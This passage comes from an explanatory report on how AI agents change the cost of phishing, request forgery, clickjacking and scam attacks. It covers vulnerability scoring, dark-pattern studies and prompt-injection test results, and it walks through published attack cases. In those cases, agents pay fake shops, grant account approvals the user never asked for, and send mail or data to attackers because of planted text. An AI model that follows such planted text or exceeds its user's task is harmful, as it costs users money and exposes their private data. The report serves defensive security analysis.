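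CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds its own assessment to many records, including whether an attacker could automate the attack. It answered yes for EchoLeak and no for GitHub Copilot, mcp-remote and OpenClaw. These answers match the user interaction values, so they don't help settle the disputed cases. If agents visited web pages on their own, the OpenClaw attack might be easy to automate too.

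### Scores that stay the same when agents arrive

An agent can also make an older flaw easier to exploit without changing its record. For example, a scorer marks user interaction as Required for a word processor flaw that attackers can exploit only when someone opens a malicious document. If a company later has agents open incoming documents, the attacker no longer needs an employee to do it. The published score stays the same because FIRST intends base scores to be constant over time and across users' environments.

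CVSS lets the company correct for this with Modified User Interaction, an environmental metric that replaces the published value with one that suits the company's own systems. A company whose browsing agents run unattended could change the OpenClaw flaw's value from Required to None, which would raise its score from 8.8 to 9.8. The company can judge this better than the vendor because it knows what its agents open and whether anyone watches them. But None would overstate the danger if the agents rarely follow links from strangers.

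FIRST recommends such adjustments, but they take work for each flaw, and scorers typically publish only the base metrics. If a security team ranks flaws by published scores, the ranking will not reflect the team's own use of agents.

### OWASP's separate score for agents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) that extends CVSS to account for the features of agents. Version 0.8 starts with a CVSS version 4 score, then brings in an agentic risk score built from ten "risk amplification factors", a multiplier for the level of threat, and a factor for the protections in place. The rationale is that the same weakness may do more harm in a system that runs continuously, remembers earlier sessions and acts through outside tools than in one that only displays text.

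OWASP also applies the method to ten broad risk categories, such as tool misuse, in which an agent is led to use a legitimate tool harmfully. Category scores can help a company decide which protections to build, but not which specific flaw to fix first.

AIVSS should do better than CVSS at distinguishing a flaw in an assistant that only reads from the same flaw in an agent with a command line. Scorers still have to decide whether an agent's click counts as user interaction, because AIVSS starts from a CVSS score that includes a value for it. Two scorers who disagree about whether user interaction for EchoLeak is None or Passive would carry that disagreement into their AIVSS scores. A scorer may also count an agent's autonomy twice, by choosing None because the agent acts without asking and then raising the agentic risk score for the same reason.

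OWASP acknowledges a more basic objection to the arithmetic in a caveat about ordinal and interval scales. On an ordinal scale, a higher number means only "more severe", so the step from 2 to 4 needn't equal the step from 6 to 8. Adding or multiplying such numbers can produce a result that looks precise but means little. OWASP also notes that agentic AI has no standard definition, so scorers may disagree about which products need the extra factors. It expects to revise the framework.

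### Severity is not probability

The CVSS formula multiplies its constants much as one would multiply the probabilities of an attack's steps, but the constants aren't probabilities. FIRST explains that its working group assigned metric values and severity levels to real vulnerabilities, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until the scores fitted those levels. The group accepted deviations of up to half a point, about half as much as the user interaction metric can change a score. When user interaction is Required, the constant is 0.62 whether a lure fools one person in two or one in a thousand, so it isn't an estimate that 62% of people click.

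The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days, and it can rank flaws differently from severity scores. EchoLeak's estimate was 7% in November 2026. GCVE (2026) lists an estimate of 24% from October for the OpenClaw flaw, which has a lower severity score and needs a visit from the victim. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists an estimate of only 0.5% for another Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw with the same CVSS rating as EchoLeak.

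EPSS estimates can also be misleading. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak for every customer at once, so attackers probably can no longer exploit the original flaw, whatever its EPSS score.

CVSS also has no good way to score an attack that works only some of the time. In version 3.1, low attack complexity means an attacker can expect "repeatable success", and every version 3.1 rating in the table has low complexity. A scorer could argue that a prompt injection that works on one attempt in twenty has high complexity. That change would lower EchoLeak's score from 9.3 to 7.5, a bigger drop than requiring user interaction would cause.

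FIRST changed this in version 4. Attack complexity no longer depends on how many attempts an attacker needs. A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers attacks that may succeed only occasionally because of conditions in the target system. FIRST's example is a race condition, where the attacker must act at the right moment. A model whose response varies from run to run might qualify, but the version 4 rating of the Aider prompt injection sets this metric to None. The other value, Present, would not distinguish a 5% success rate from a 95% one.

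Finally, some flaws never get a CVE record. These records are most useful when customers have to find and update a vulnerable product, and customers don't have to do that for a hosted service such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft still published a record for EchoLeak, tagged as affecting only a hosted service, but a vendor could fix a similar flaw without telling anyone. Records can also arrive late for software that customers install. The Gemini CLI flaw had the maximum score but no CVE number when The Hacker News reported on it in April 2026. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* now lists it as CVE-2026-12537.

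A rise in the share of records marked None could therefore mean that agents have removed human steps, vendors now publish more flaws in hosted services, or scorers have changed how they read the metric. Researchers have to test agents to find out how often they do what an attacker wants.

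## Are agents easier to deceive than people?

Two studies that tested people and AI agents on the same websites reached different conclusions. Both used dark patterns, designs such as pre-ticked paid extras that steer visitors into choices they didn't intend. Ordinary companies use dark patterns to sell things, so the studies show how easily a page misleads a person or an agent, not how often criminals succeed.

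### The same websites, with people and with agents

For *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that added dark patterns to 55 real websites as the pages loaded. Most of the sites belonged to shops, restaurants and travel companies. The researchers gave 29 people 10 to 20 everyday tasks each, such as putting a particular jacket in a shopping basket, and told them only that the study was about online shopping. They also ran five agents on all 313 tasks. People avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns. The best agent avoided 68.3%, and the other four avoided between 62.4% and 66.0%. The researchers found no statistically significant overall difference between people and agents.

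A sample of 29 people could easily miss a modest difference. The participants were also young, well educated and used to shopping online. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which older and less educated people were more susceptible. An agent that only matches these participants might still do better than many of the people it would shop for.

People and agents mostly failed on the same designs. When a site hid an extra fee behind a click, people found it 17.6% of the time and agents between 8% and 15%. Nearly all people and agents ignored a large, bright button that promoted an unwanted choice. The clearest differences were between types of agent. Two agents that worked only from screenshots each avoided 65.5% of pop-up adverts. Browser Use, an open-source agent that also reads the page's code, avoided at least 93%, probably because the code revealed close buttons that were hard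 to see. The screenshot agents did better on adverts disguised as ordinary buttons, where Browser Use sometimes picked out the button but missed the small label marking it as an advert.

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) found in *DECEPTICON* that dark patterns worked much more often on agents than on people. They created 600 tasks on artificial websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones, and recruited 200 people, who completed 1,600 tasks in total. On the artificial sites, the dark patterns worked on people 31.0% of the time and on the six agents 59.6% to 78.5% of the time. On the saved copies, the rates were 33.4% for people and 55.0% to 71.4% for agents. When the researchers removed the dark patterns from the artificial sites, every agent completed at least 98% of its tasks and none produced the unwanted outcome, so the agents' failures came from the dark patterns and not from a general inability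 to do the tasks.

Three models appear in both studies. The table shows how often dark patterns worked on them and on people.

| Who did the task | SusBench | DECEPTICON, artificial sites | DECEPTICON, real sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 31.0% | 33.4% |
| GPT-5 | 31.7% | 70.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% | 75.6% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.0% or 37.6%, depending on the agent software | 68.3% | 67.5% |

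The studies report almost identical results for people but different results for agents. The choice of model can't explain this difference, because the same models did about twice as badly in DECEPTICON.

The tasks probably explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. For SusBench, Guo and colleagues wrote instructions specific enough that an agent wouldn't need to ask a follow-up question, and many of their dark patterns promoted something unrelated to the task, such as a free trial. Some DECEPTICON tasks left a judgement to the agent, such as choosing the "best" product, and a false claim about popularity or scarcity could influence that judgement. Fake signs of popularity worked on agents less than 8% of the time in SusBench. In DECEPTICON, they worked on agents between 60% and 94% of the time, but on people 17.7% of the time.

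DECEPTICON and SusBench also tested different mixes of designs. DECEPTICON included obstruction, where a site puts obstacles in the way of the choice the user wants. Obstruction worked on agents at least 85% of the time and on people 44% of the time. SusBench had no equivalent category, and four of its nine types rarely worked on either agents or people.

Two other differences between the studies probably matter less. First, they ran the models inside different agent software. Guo and colleagues used Browser Use for three of their five agents, and it was also the least susceptible software in DECEPTICON. But dark patterns still worked on it 59.6% of the time there, with a different model. Second, Cuvin and colleagues had an agent try out each artificial site and used the result to make the dark pattern harder to avoid, which may have put agents at a disadvantage on those sites. They did this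 only once per site, though, and the gap was nearly as large on the copies of real websites.

An agent may do as well as a competent shopper when its instructions are precise, but much worse when a misleading page concerns a decision the user has left open. People often leave decisions open because spelling out every detail makes delegating much less convenient.

### Do larger models resist better?

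Cuvin and colleagues found instead that dark patterns worked more often on larger models. They tested four sizes of Qwen-2.5-VL, a family of models trained on the same data, and the patterns worked 38.5% of the time on the smallest and 73.7% on the largest. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash write much longer reasoning before it acted raised the rate from 37.6% to 71.2%. More reasoning made no clear difference for OpenAI's o3.

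Competence may explain part of this pattern. The smallest Qwen model completed 11.7% of its tasks and the largest 38.6%. An agent that fails before reaching the checkout can't buy the extra item that the site slipped into its basket. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, similarly found that the best performers among six agents were the most vulnerable. A single dark pattern worked on the six agents 41% of the time on average.

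Competence doesn't fully explain whether an agent is deceived, because longer reasoning can give misleading text another chance to affect its decision. In one DECEPTICON task, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a short reasoning limit closed a pop-up and dismissed it as marketing. With a long limit, it also closed the pop-up, but later reconsidered the advert's claim as possible evidence that the product was good, and bought the product.

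Dark patterns worked less often on GPT-5 than on the older GPT-4o, so newer models weren't always easier to deceive. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size effect may not hold for current ones.

### How often people fall for phishing

The best data on how often people fall for phishing comes from employers that send their own staff simulated phishing emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed ten such emails that UC San Diego Health sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. The share of recipients who clicked ranged from 1.82% for an email about an Outlook password to 30.80% for one about holiday policy. Over the eight-month study, 56% of employees clicked at least once. Training lowered the average click rate by only 1.7 percentage points.

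Average click rates vary between workplaces. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reports a click rate of 12.47% across 192,840 simulated emails from 2016 to 2020. Verizon's latest median is lower, at 1.4% for email simulations and 2% for phone-based ones, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. Because the content of the email can change the rate more than tenfold, there is no single human click rate to compare with an agent's.

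Employers' phishing simulations also make people look more resistant than they are, because they count every email sent, including those that nobody opens. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, recipients opened only about 35% of emails in the campaigns that tracked opens. Someone who never opened an email hasn't resisted it, whereas a tested agent usually reads everything it receives.

Counting clicks makes people look easier to deceive than they are, because a click is often only an early step. In the campaigns that also asked for a password, 2.99% of recipients entered one. Many agent tests count only the final harmful action, such as a payment or a disclosure. Real phishing also has to get past spam filters, which UC San Diego Health had set to let its simulations through. A fair comparison would send the same messages to people and agents doing the same work, and count the same final action.

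### From ten out of ten to almost none

Agents were easy to deceive in early 2025. Researchers at Columbia University tested several, including Anthropic's Computer Use, with attacks that *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes as trivial to carry out. The researchers planted links on Reddit that led agents to a website under their control. According to *Phishing for Agents*, a summary of the work, every agent that reached the site gave away card details in ten out of ten trials. Every agent also sent a fraudulent email from its user's account in ten out of ten. Ten trials can't rule out a somewhat lower success rate, since an attack that works 74% of the time would still succeed ten times in a row about 5% of the time.

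Agents built on GPT-4o did somewhat better against a wider range of deceptions. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of agent software with that model, and the attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average.

The rates were far lower in a July 2026 test by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned and published in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs wrote 72 prompt injection scenarios in which a successful attack would cause serious harm, such as fraud or data theft, and ran each one ten times. It tested two agents used mainly for programming, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with and without an automated check on their actions.

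None of the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with Claude Code's automated check. Without that check, an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Codex's automated check and 19.03% with full access.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, although Trajectory Labs hid the scenarios from it. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they might work better on other Claude models than on OpenAI's. But Anthropic may also have trained its newer models to resist whatever had worked on the older one.

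The test doesn't show whether these agents were harder to deceive than people, because no people faced the 72 scenarios. The human study in the same article was about approving dangerous commands. The test also left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions, because Trajectory Labs used its own software to connect the agents to a browser. OpenAI released a new version of its automated check shortly before Anthropic published the results.

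It also covered only attacks that try to divert an agent from its user's task. Ordinary fraud doesn't have to do that, because an agent asked to buy a television can pay a fake shop while doing what its user asked. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites from reports by victims, watchdogs and authorities, and gave agents ordinary tasks to complete on them. The six models tested, which included smaller ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5, took the final step, such as making a payment, on between 11% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 35% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of the scam sites.

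The result depended heavily on what the scammer wanted. Agents went ahead in 28% of the scams that involved making a payment, but in only 2% of those that involved handing over passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. An agent built on one of these models may therefore be a much better target for a fake shop than for the fake login page of classic phishing.

Agents often fell for scams that they could recognise. In 45% of the cases where an agent went ahead, it had already mentioned a specific risk on the site. When asked directly whether each site was a scam, the agents correctly identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of the sites that had deceived them. Agents that expressed concern and went ahead anyway usually cited the user's request as the reason. Adding a one-sentence warning about scams to the request lowered the deception rate by 24 percentage points in the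 three models tested this way. With the warning, their completion rate for tasks on legitimate sites also fell by 3 percentage points.

The study didn't compare agents with people, so these rates may be better or worse than a typical shopper's. Real scams may also be harder to spot, because Wu and colleagues made sure every site showed a sign of fraud before the final step, adding one themselves to about half of the sites.

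### Why a low success rate may not be enough

An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a success rate of 0.09% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9991¹⁰⁰, or about 8.6%. The table applies this formula to the three nonzero success rates in the Trajectory Labs test.

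| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.6% | 59.4% | 770 |
| 5.83% | 45.2% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | 12 |
| 19.03% | 87.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 4 |

An agent that reads its user's mail every day could encounter 100 attempts to deceive it without anyone noticing. If a company has 1,000 such agents, an attacker could make 1,000 attempts with a single mailing.

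The lowest rates are also the least certain. If the 0.09% is an average over three models with 720 attempts each, it comes from only two successes in 2,160 attempts. A true rate of 0.25% would produce two or fewer successes about 9% of the time, and at that rate 100 attempts would have a 22% chance of at least one success. A result of zero is also uncertain, because ten runs of one scenario provide less information than ten different scenarios. If 4% of all comparable attacks worked every time, a random selection of 72 attacks would still include none of them about 5% of the time.

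### When attempts are not independent

The formula can be badly wrong if attempts resemble one another. An average success rate of 0.09% could mean that every attack has a 0.09% chance each time, or that 0.09% of attacks always work and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating one randomly chosen attack 100 times is no better than trying it once. Trying 100 different attacks would still give about an 8.6% chance of finding one that works, and that attack would almost certainly work again.

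Real agents seem to fall between these extremes. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attacks on the strongest model rarely succeeded, but those that did often worked again.

Attempts on one person aren't independent either. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, employees who had clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next 20.04% of the time, compared with 9.25% for those who hadn't. Because some people click repeatedly, fewer different people fall victim than the formula predicts. The figures from Ho and colleagues give an average click rate of about 12.7% and seven or eight emails per employee. If clicks were independent, a little over 60% of employees would have clicked at least once, but 56% did.

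Defenders can also make later attempts less likely to succeed. A company that notices the first few failed attacks may block the sender, and a vendor may change the model or its filters. If somebody is watching for them, a hundred attempts on the same agent over a year may be less dangerous than the formula implies.

### Attackers who adapt

Real attackers can change an attack that fails, so they may succeed much more often than a test with a fixed set of attacks suggests. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) measured this difference with six agents that handle email. It first tested them on phishing emails from public collections, several of which date from the 2000s. All six agents identified every phishing email and complied with none of the requests. The agents look much safer than the hospital employees here, but the agents' models may have seen these emails in training.

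The researchers then used an automated process that repeatedly adjusted how it wrote new emails, keeping the changes that made a particular agent perform worse. They combined missed phishing, compliance and classification errors into a susceptibility score from 0 (safest) to 1 (worst). The score for Qwen3.7-Plus rose from 0.12 with unadapted new emails to 0.95 with adapted ones. Scores also rose substantially for Kimi-K2.5, Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4. A buyer with only the first test's results would have had no reason to prefer any of the six agents.

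Adaptation didn't work on every agent. Claude Sonnet 5 identified every phishing email and complied with none, including those adapted to other agents. Gemini 3.5 Flash also resisted emails adapted to it, but it missed a third of the emails produced by a more general method, which drew on the results for all six agents. The general method also worked against four of nine further agents. Each of those four identified fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%. The exact rates are uncertain because the batches of emails were small and the agents only chose actions and drafted replies, without carrying anything out.

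Trajectory Labs adapted its attacks to Claude Opus 4.7, but not to any of the models whose results Anthropic published. The 0% and 0.09% rates are therefore for attacks developed against a different model. The test doesn't show how much higher the rates would be if an attacker had practiced on the model being attacked.

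## Which attacks through mail and web pages become cheaper?

Phishing, forged web requests and misdirected clicks can become cheaper when an agent reads text from strangers and has access to its user's accounts. In phishing, the agent may click the link, or even complete the whole purchase, in the user's place. Forged requests can get past defences that websites have relied on for years, and attacks that misdirect clicks no longer require the victim to click on anything. Most of the evidence comes from researchers' demonstrations. Criminals have begun trying similar attacks on live websites, but it is harder to establish whether they have made money from them.

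### Phishing and fake shops

In August 2025, Guardio tried three scams on the Comet browser. For one, it used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart shop from a single prompt, which took ten seconds. A victim would still have to reach the shop, perhaps through an advert or a search result, and ask Comet to buy something. In the runs where Comet paid, nobody looked at the page between that request and the payment. Google Safe Browsing, which warns people about known dangerous sites, was active in Comet but did not block the shop. A list of known sites offers little protection against new ones that can be built this quickly.

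The bank email came from a newly created ProtonMail address and claimed to be from an investment manager at Wells Fargo, a US bank. It linked to a real phishing page that criminals had been running for several days. Comet listed the email as a task from the bank, opened the link without checking it, asked the user to log in and helped to fill in the form. The user no longer had to read the email or click the link for the attack to work, but still had to enter a password. In the fake shop attack, the user didn't have to enter card details because they were already saved in the browser.

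Someone who handles this email personally sees the ProtonMail address, then the link's destination, then the address of the login page, and can stop at any of these points before giving anything away. Comet's user starts at the login page, after reading a task list that describes the email as coming from the bank and omits the ProtonMail address, the best evidence that it doesn't. A browser normally shows the web address above the page, so Guardio exaggerates slightly in saying that the user never gets a chance to question it. But people tend to check an address when something has made them suspicious, and here their own software has opened the page.

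In the invented mailing from earlier, 135 of the 2,700 people who opened the email clicked, and 27 of those did what the attacker wanted. If agents took all 2,700 to a fake login page and the same share, a fifth, typed a password, the attacker would have 540 victims instead of 27. The true gain would probably be smaller, because people who ignore links are likely to be warier than people who click them, though the agent's apparent endorsement of the page would tend to increase it. Guardio's test can't show which effect is larger, because it gives no success rate for the bank email.

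In the third test, a message posing as a doctor's office linked to "recent blood test results", and the user asked Comet to deal with it. The link led to a fake captcha. Comet should have left the captcha to its user, but hidden text on the page led it to click a button that downloaded a file. A user watching the screen would have seen only an ordinary checkbox. Guardio used a harmless file but points out that it could have been malware. A downloaded program usually does nothing until someone or something opens it, so the attack may have needed another step.

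Guardio's write-up mentions no response from Perplexity. Later demonstrations suggest that the general problem outlasted the 2025 versions of these products. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, to bypass their own safeguards. In August 2026 Zenity presented a group of attacks it calls PleaseFix. According to the Russian news report *Письмо в ящике, хаос в браузере* (Antipov, 2026), the victim only has to ask a browser agent to sort through their mail, without opening the attacker's email themselves, and the agent may then read files, send data to the attacker or help take over accounts.

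How often such attacks work depends heavily on the model. *ANGLER* (2026) tested agents against several kinds of malicious content in web pages, using an attacker that adapts to the agent. Depending on the kind of content, the attacks succeeded 29% to 42% of the time against GPT-4o, but at most 0.5% of the time against the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol. Across all the models tested, agents engaged with malicious pop-ups 52.4% of the time but completed the attacker's goal only 17.1% of the time, so counting first clicks overstates the damage, much as it does in phishing simulations with people.

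### Forged requests and injected scripts

Cross-site request forgery and cross-site scripting have always required little of the victim, so websites and browsers had to contain them with technical defences. In January 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed that agents can get around those defences. Its report, *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, describes successful attacks on several browsers with built-in agents. The report doesn't name the browsers because their vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and a vendor agree on when to publish a flaw. Users therefore can't tell from it whether their own browser was affected or has since been repaired.

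The most important of the older defences is the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one origin reading pages from another. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) defines an origin as the scheme, host and port of a page, which for most purposes means the website. A malicious page in one tab therefore can't read a bank balance in another, even if the user is logged in to the bank. The policy also limits request forgery, because the attacker's page can't read the bank's reply to a forged request.

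Unlike a script that belongs to one site, an agent can read an attacker's page, open the user's bank and then visit a third site, and the text from all three ends up in the same model's input. The browser automatically attaches the user's login cookies at each site, which Trail of Bits identifies as the reason its attack could reach data on other sites. Trail of Bits calls the attack "functionally identical" to request forgery, but it is arguably worse because the agent can read the reply and pass it on.

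The usual protections against request forgery are secret form tokens and limits on when browsers send cookies. Both check where a request came from, so they don't help much when the attacker's site supplies only text and an agent sends the request from the user's browser. An agent that opens a website's real form receives the token just as a user would, and the browser may send its cookies because the request looks like the user's own.

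The table compares three of the attacks with their older counterparts.

| Older attack | What the victim had to do | What the victim did in the agent version | What the attacker achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting through a link | Follow the link | Asked the agent about an attacker's page or PDF | False answers, such as a wrong name for the first person on the moon |
| Cross-site scripting stored on a site | View the page | Asked for a summary of their Instagram page or latest message | Names of contacts or parts of private messages |
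| Cross-site request forgery | Visit the attacker's page while logged in elsewhere | Asked for a summary of the attacker's page | Private data from another site where the user was logged in |

In another attack, the agent silently logged the user in to the attacker's account, where the user might enter private information, thinking the account was their own. In a different attack, the agent inferred the user's location from personalised search results and sent it to the attacker.

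The Instagram attack began with a direct message from the attacker. Instagram correctly displayed the message as text, so it had no scripting flaw to fix. A website's owner can fix ordinary cross-site scripting for every visitor, but this weakness was in the user's browser. Trail of Bits warns that any site that shows content from other users, including Reddit, LinkedIn and Wikipedia, could carry the same attack.

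These attacks still need a step from the victim that phishing no longer does. The victim once had to visit a page and now has to ask for a summary, which is about as easy for the attacker to get. The attacker also needs the victim to use a browser with an AI agent, and the model to comply. The agent versions are easy mainly in comparison with the same attacks on a well-defended website today, which would usually fail.

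Agents also move data between sites when nobody is attacking them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, found that existing products frequently broke the same-origin policy in harmless tasks as well as under attack. Harmless tasks can require such transfers, as when a user wants an agent to copy an address from an email into a map. A browser that blocked them all would be safer but could not do much of what people want from it.

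Some websites ask the user to approve a connection before an outside application can use their account. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, text planted in a page led browser agents to give this approval on another site, although the user had asked them only to read and summarise a page. To get the same approval from a person, an attacker would have to get them to the consent page and persuade them to accept.

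### Misdirected clicks

In an older attack called clickjacking, a web page hides a real button, such as one that confirms a purchase, under something the visitor wants to click. The victim has to visit the attacker's page and click in the right place. A website can prevent clickjacking by blocking other sites from embedding its pages.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) shows that an attacker can misdirect an agent's click from within a genuine website. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise a product's reviews, and a review posted by the attacker makes the agent click "Buy Now" instead of opening more reviews. The victim doesn't visit a malicious page or click anything, and the attacker only needs to be able to post a review.

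The planted text doesn't tell the agent to buy anything. The researchers distinguish three parts of what a model receives: the instructions I, trusted data T that the agent's own software supplies, and untrusted data U that outsiders can write. An attacker can add text A only to U. In the familiar kind of prompt injection, the model responds roughly as if A had been among its instructions:

Model(I, T, U + A) ≈ Model(I + A, T, U)

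In agent data injection, it responds as if A had been part of the trusted data:

Model(I, T, U + A) ≈ Model(I, T + A, U)

The agent carries on with the user's task, but with false information about the page. The attack is therefore hard to catch with defences that look for suspicious instructions or check whether the agent is still doing what the user asked. Against some of the best existing defences, Choi and colleagues found that ordinary instruction attacks succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while data injection succeeded up to 50% of the time. Without those defences, false web page data misled models between 33.3% and 100% of the time. Trajectory Labs measured very low rates for Anthropic's models, but its test covered attempts to divert an agent from its task, so those rates may be a poor guide to this attack.

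The misdirected click worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the web agent Nanobrowser. It failed on ChatGPT Atlas because of the way Atlas labels the parts of a page. Claude in Chrome asked the user to confirm the click, but its message didn't name the button or give a reason, so the user couldn't tell this click from a legitimate one. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the flaws the researchers reported to them, some of which involved attacks on programming agents. Nanobrowser's developers had not replied by the time the paper was written.

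The harm a wrong click can do depends on the website. Many shops ask for payment details or a final confirmation after the first button, and the agent would have to complete those steps as well. The danger is greatest where a single click in a logged-in account can buy, delete or share something.

### SearchLeak and the remaining click

Some attacks on AI assistants still need a person to click, but do nothing more. In *SearchLeak* (15 June 2026), the security company Varonis describes one against Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. When the victim clicked a link, Copilot searched their mailbox and sent what it found to the attacker. The victim didn't have to type a password or approve anything. The attack could expose emails, security codes, meeting details and company files, because Copilot can search whatever its user is allowed to see.

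SearchLeak required the victim to click a link, while EchoLeak needed only an email and a routine question to Copilot. SearchLeak's click was easy to get, though, because the link led to a genuine Microsoft address. Filters that block suspicious sites would let it through, and an employee who checked the destination, as trained, would find nothing wrong. Varonis advises users to be careful with long, encoded links to Microsoft services, but legitimate links can look like that too.

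Based on the click and password rates in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, an attack that needs only a click would catch about four times as many people as one that also needs a password. But a stolen password can be worth more than the results of one search, so the profit may not be four times as high.

SearchLeak needed all three of its separate flaws to work, and two were of kinds that web developers have known about for many years. According to Microsoft's record of the problem, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the company had fully dealt with it on its own servers and knew of no exploitation.

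The severity ratings for this one-click flaw also differ on user interaction. Microsoft marked it as Required and scored the flaw 6.5, while the National Vulnerability Database marked it as None and scored the flaw 7.5, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*. Changing only the interaction value in the CVSS formula produces exactly that difference. Microsoft's choice is easier to defend here because the victim has to click a link the attacker sent.

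### What attackers have tried on live websites

People have already planted instructions for AI systems on the public web, but most have little to do with theft. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive and found 12,075 such instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Website operators had planted about 81% of these on their own sites. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387. Common aims were to stop AI systems from using a site's content, to expose automated visitors and to improve a company's reputation.

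About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, so they were clearly meant for machines. The researchers tested a selection of them on 13 models that had to summarise web pages, and the models complied at most 8% of the time. When the models received the page with its structure intact instead of as plain text, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed instructions with unusual wording and probably most data injection.

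Google ran similar scans and reported in April 2026 that malicious cases had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no total, and it described the attempts at data theft as few and unsophisticated. Many seemed to be pranks or experiments. The scans left out most social media, where strangers can write to a user directly. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a more recent collection, contains 32,187 entries based on injections that appeared on live web pages up to September 2026. Its entries pair pages with tasks for an agent, so the number isn't comparable with a count of infected pages. The collection also includes attempts regardless of whether they succeeded.

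The security company Zscaler found two campaigns in July 2026 that look much more like ordinary crime. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that posed as documentation for a programming component. Hidden text on the site presented a $3 payment as a normal step towards getting a licence key. The attacker had filled the site with search terms so that an agent looking for help with a programming problem might find it. The attacker also had ten code repositories that linked to similar sites. The site showed the payment options to people too, so the attacker was still targeting humans as well as agents.

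To find out whether agents would pay, Zscaler built one with a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four paid: two older Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. A person might well question even a small unexpected charge from an unknown website, but an agent with permission to spend could pay it as part of a longer job, and its user might not notice the $3 charge.

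The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text described the fake to AI systems as the official site. None of the 26 models treated the fake as official when they had the real site for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 did so in one version of the test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another. An agent's recommendation alone doesn't lose any money, but it may send the user to the fake site.

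Zscaler says its results demonstrate "measurable real-world impact", but although the websites were real, no real payments were made. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and Zscaler suspects it came from earlier attacks. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents with an AI-generated summary, nevertheless states that the campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler's report doesn't support that claim, so someone using the database to count incidents would record a theft when Zscaler had confirmed only an attempt.

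Criminals also sell tools that produce emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions for agents. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month, according to *Notes from Underground*, the security company Proofpoint's account of adverts on closed criminal forums, which several news reports drew on in August 2026. Earlier malicious calendar invitations needed the victim to follow a link. The new ones can appear in a calendar before the victim accepts them, and an agent may read them when it summarises the day's meetings.

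An advert doesn't show that a tool works. Proofpoint itself doubts whether an agent would read the text that one of the tools hides in PDFs. It also says that the great majority of reports about prompt injection still come from research and speculation, not observed attacks.

Its explanation is that criminals have little reason to change while deceiving people works so well. The price of the tools roughly indicates when they would switch. If tricking a person costs $10 per victim, as in the invented example, a $150 monthly subscription must bring in more than 15 victims a month to beat spending the same money on tricking people.

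## Which attacks through commands, code and packages become cheaper?

A misled browser agent can do only what websites allow. A coding agent, which writes and runs software for its user, can also run commands and install programs. Researchers have used false error reports to make coding agents at real companies run the researchers' code. In at least one confirmed incident, an agent took a step that an attacker would otherwise have needed a person to take. In other well-known incidents, AI made little difference or its role is still unclear.

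### Why developers' computers are a special case

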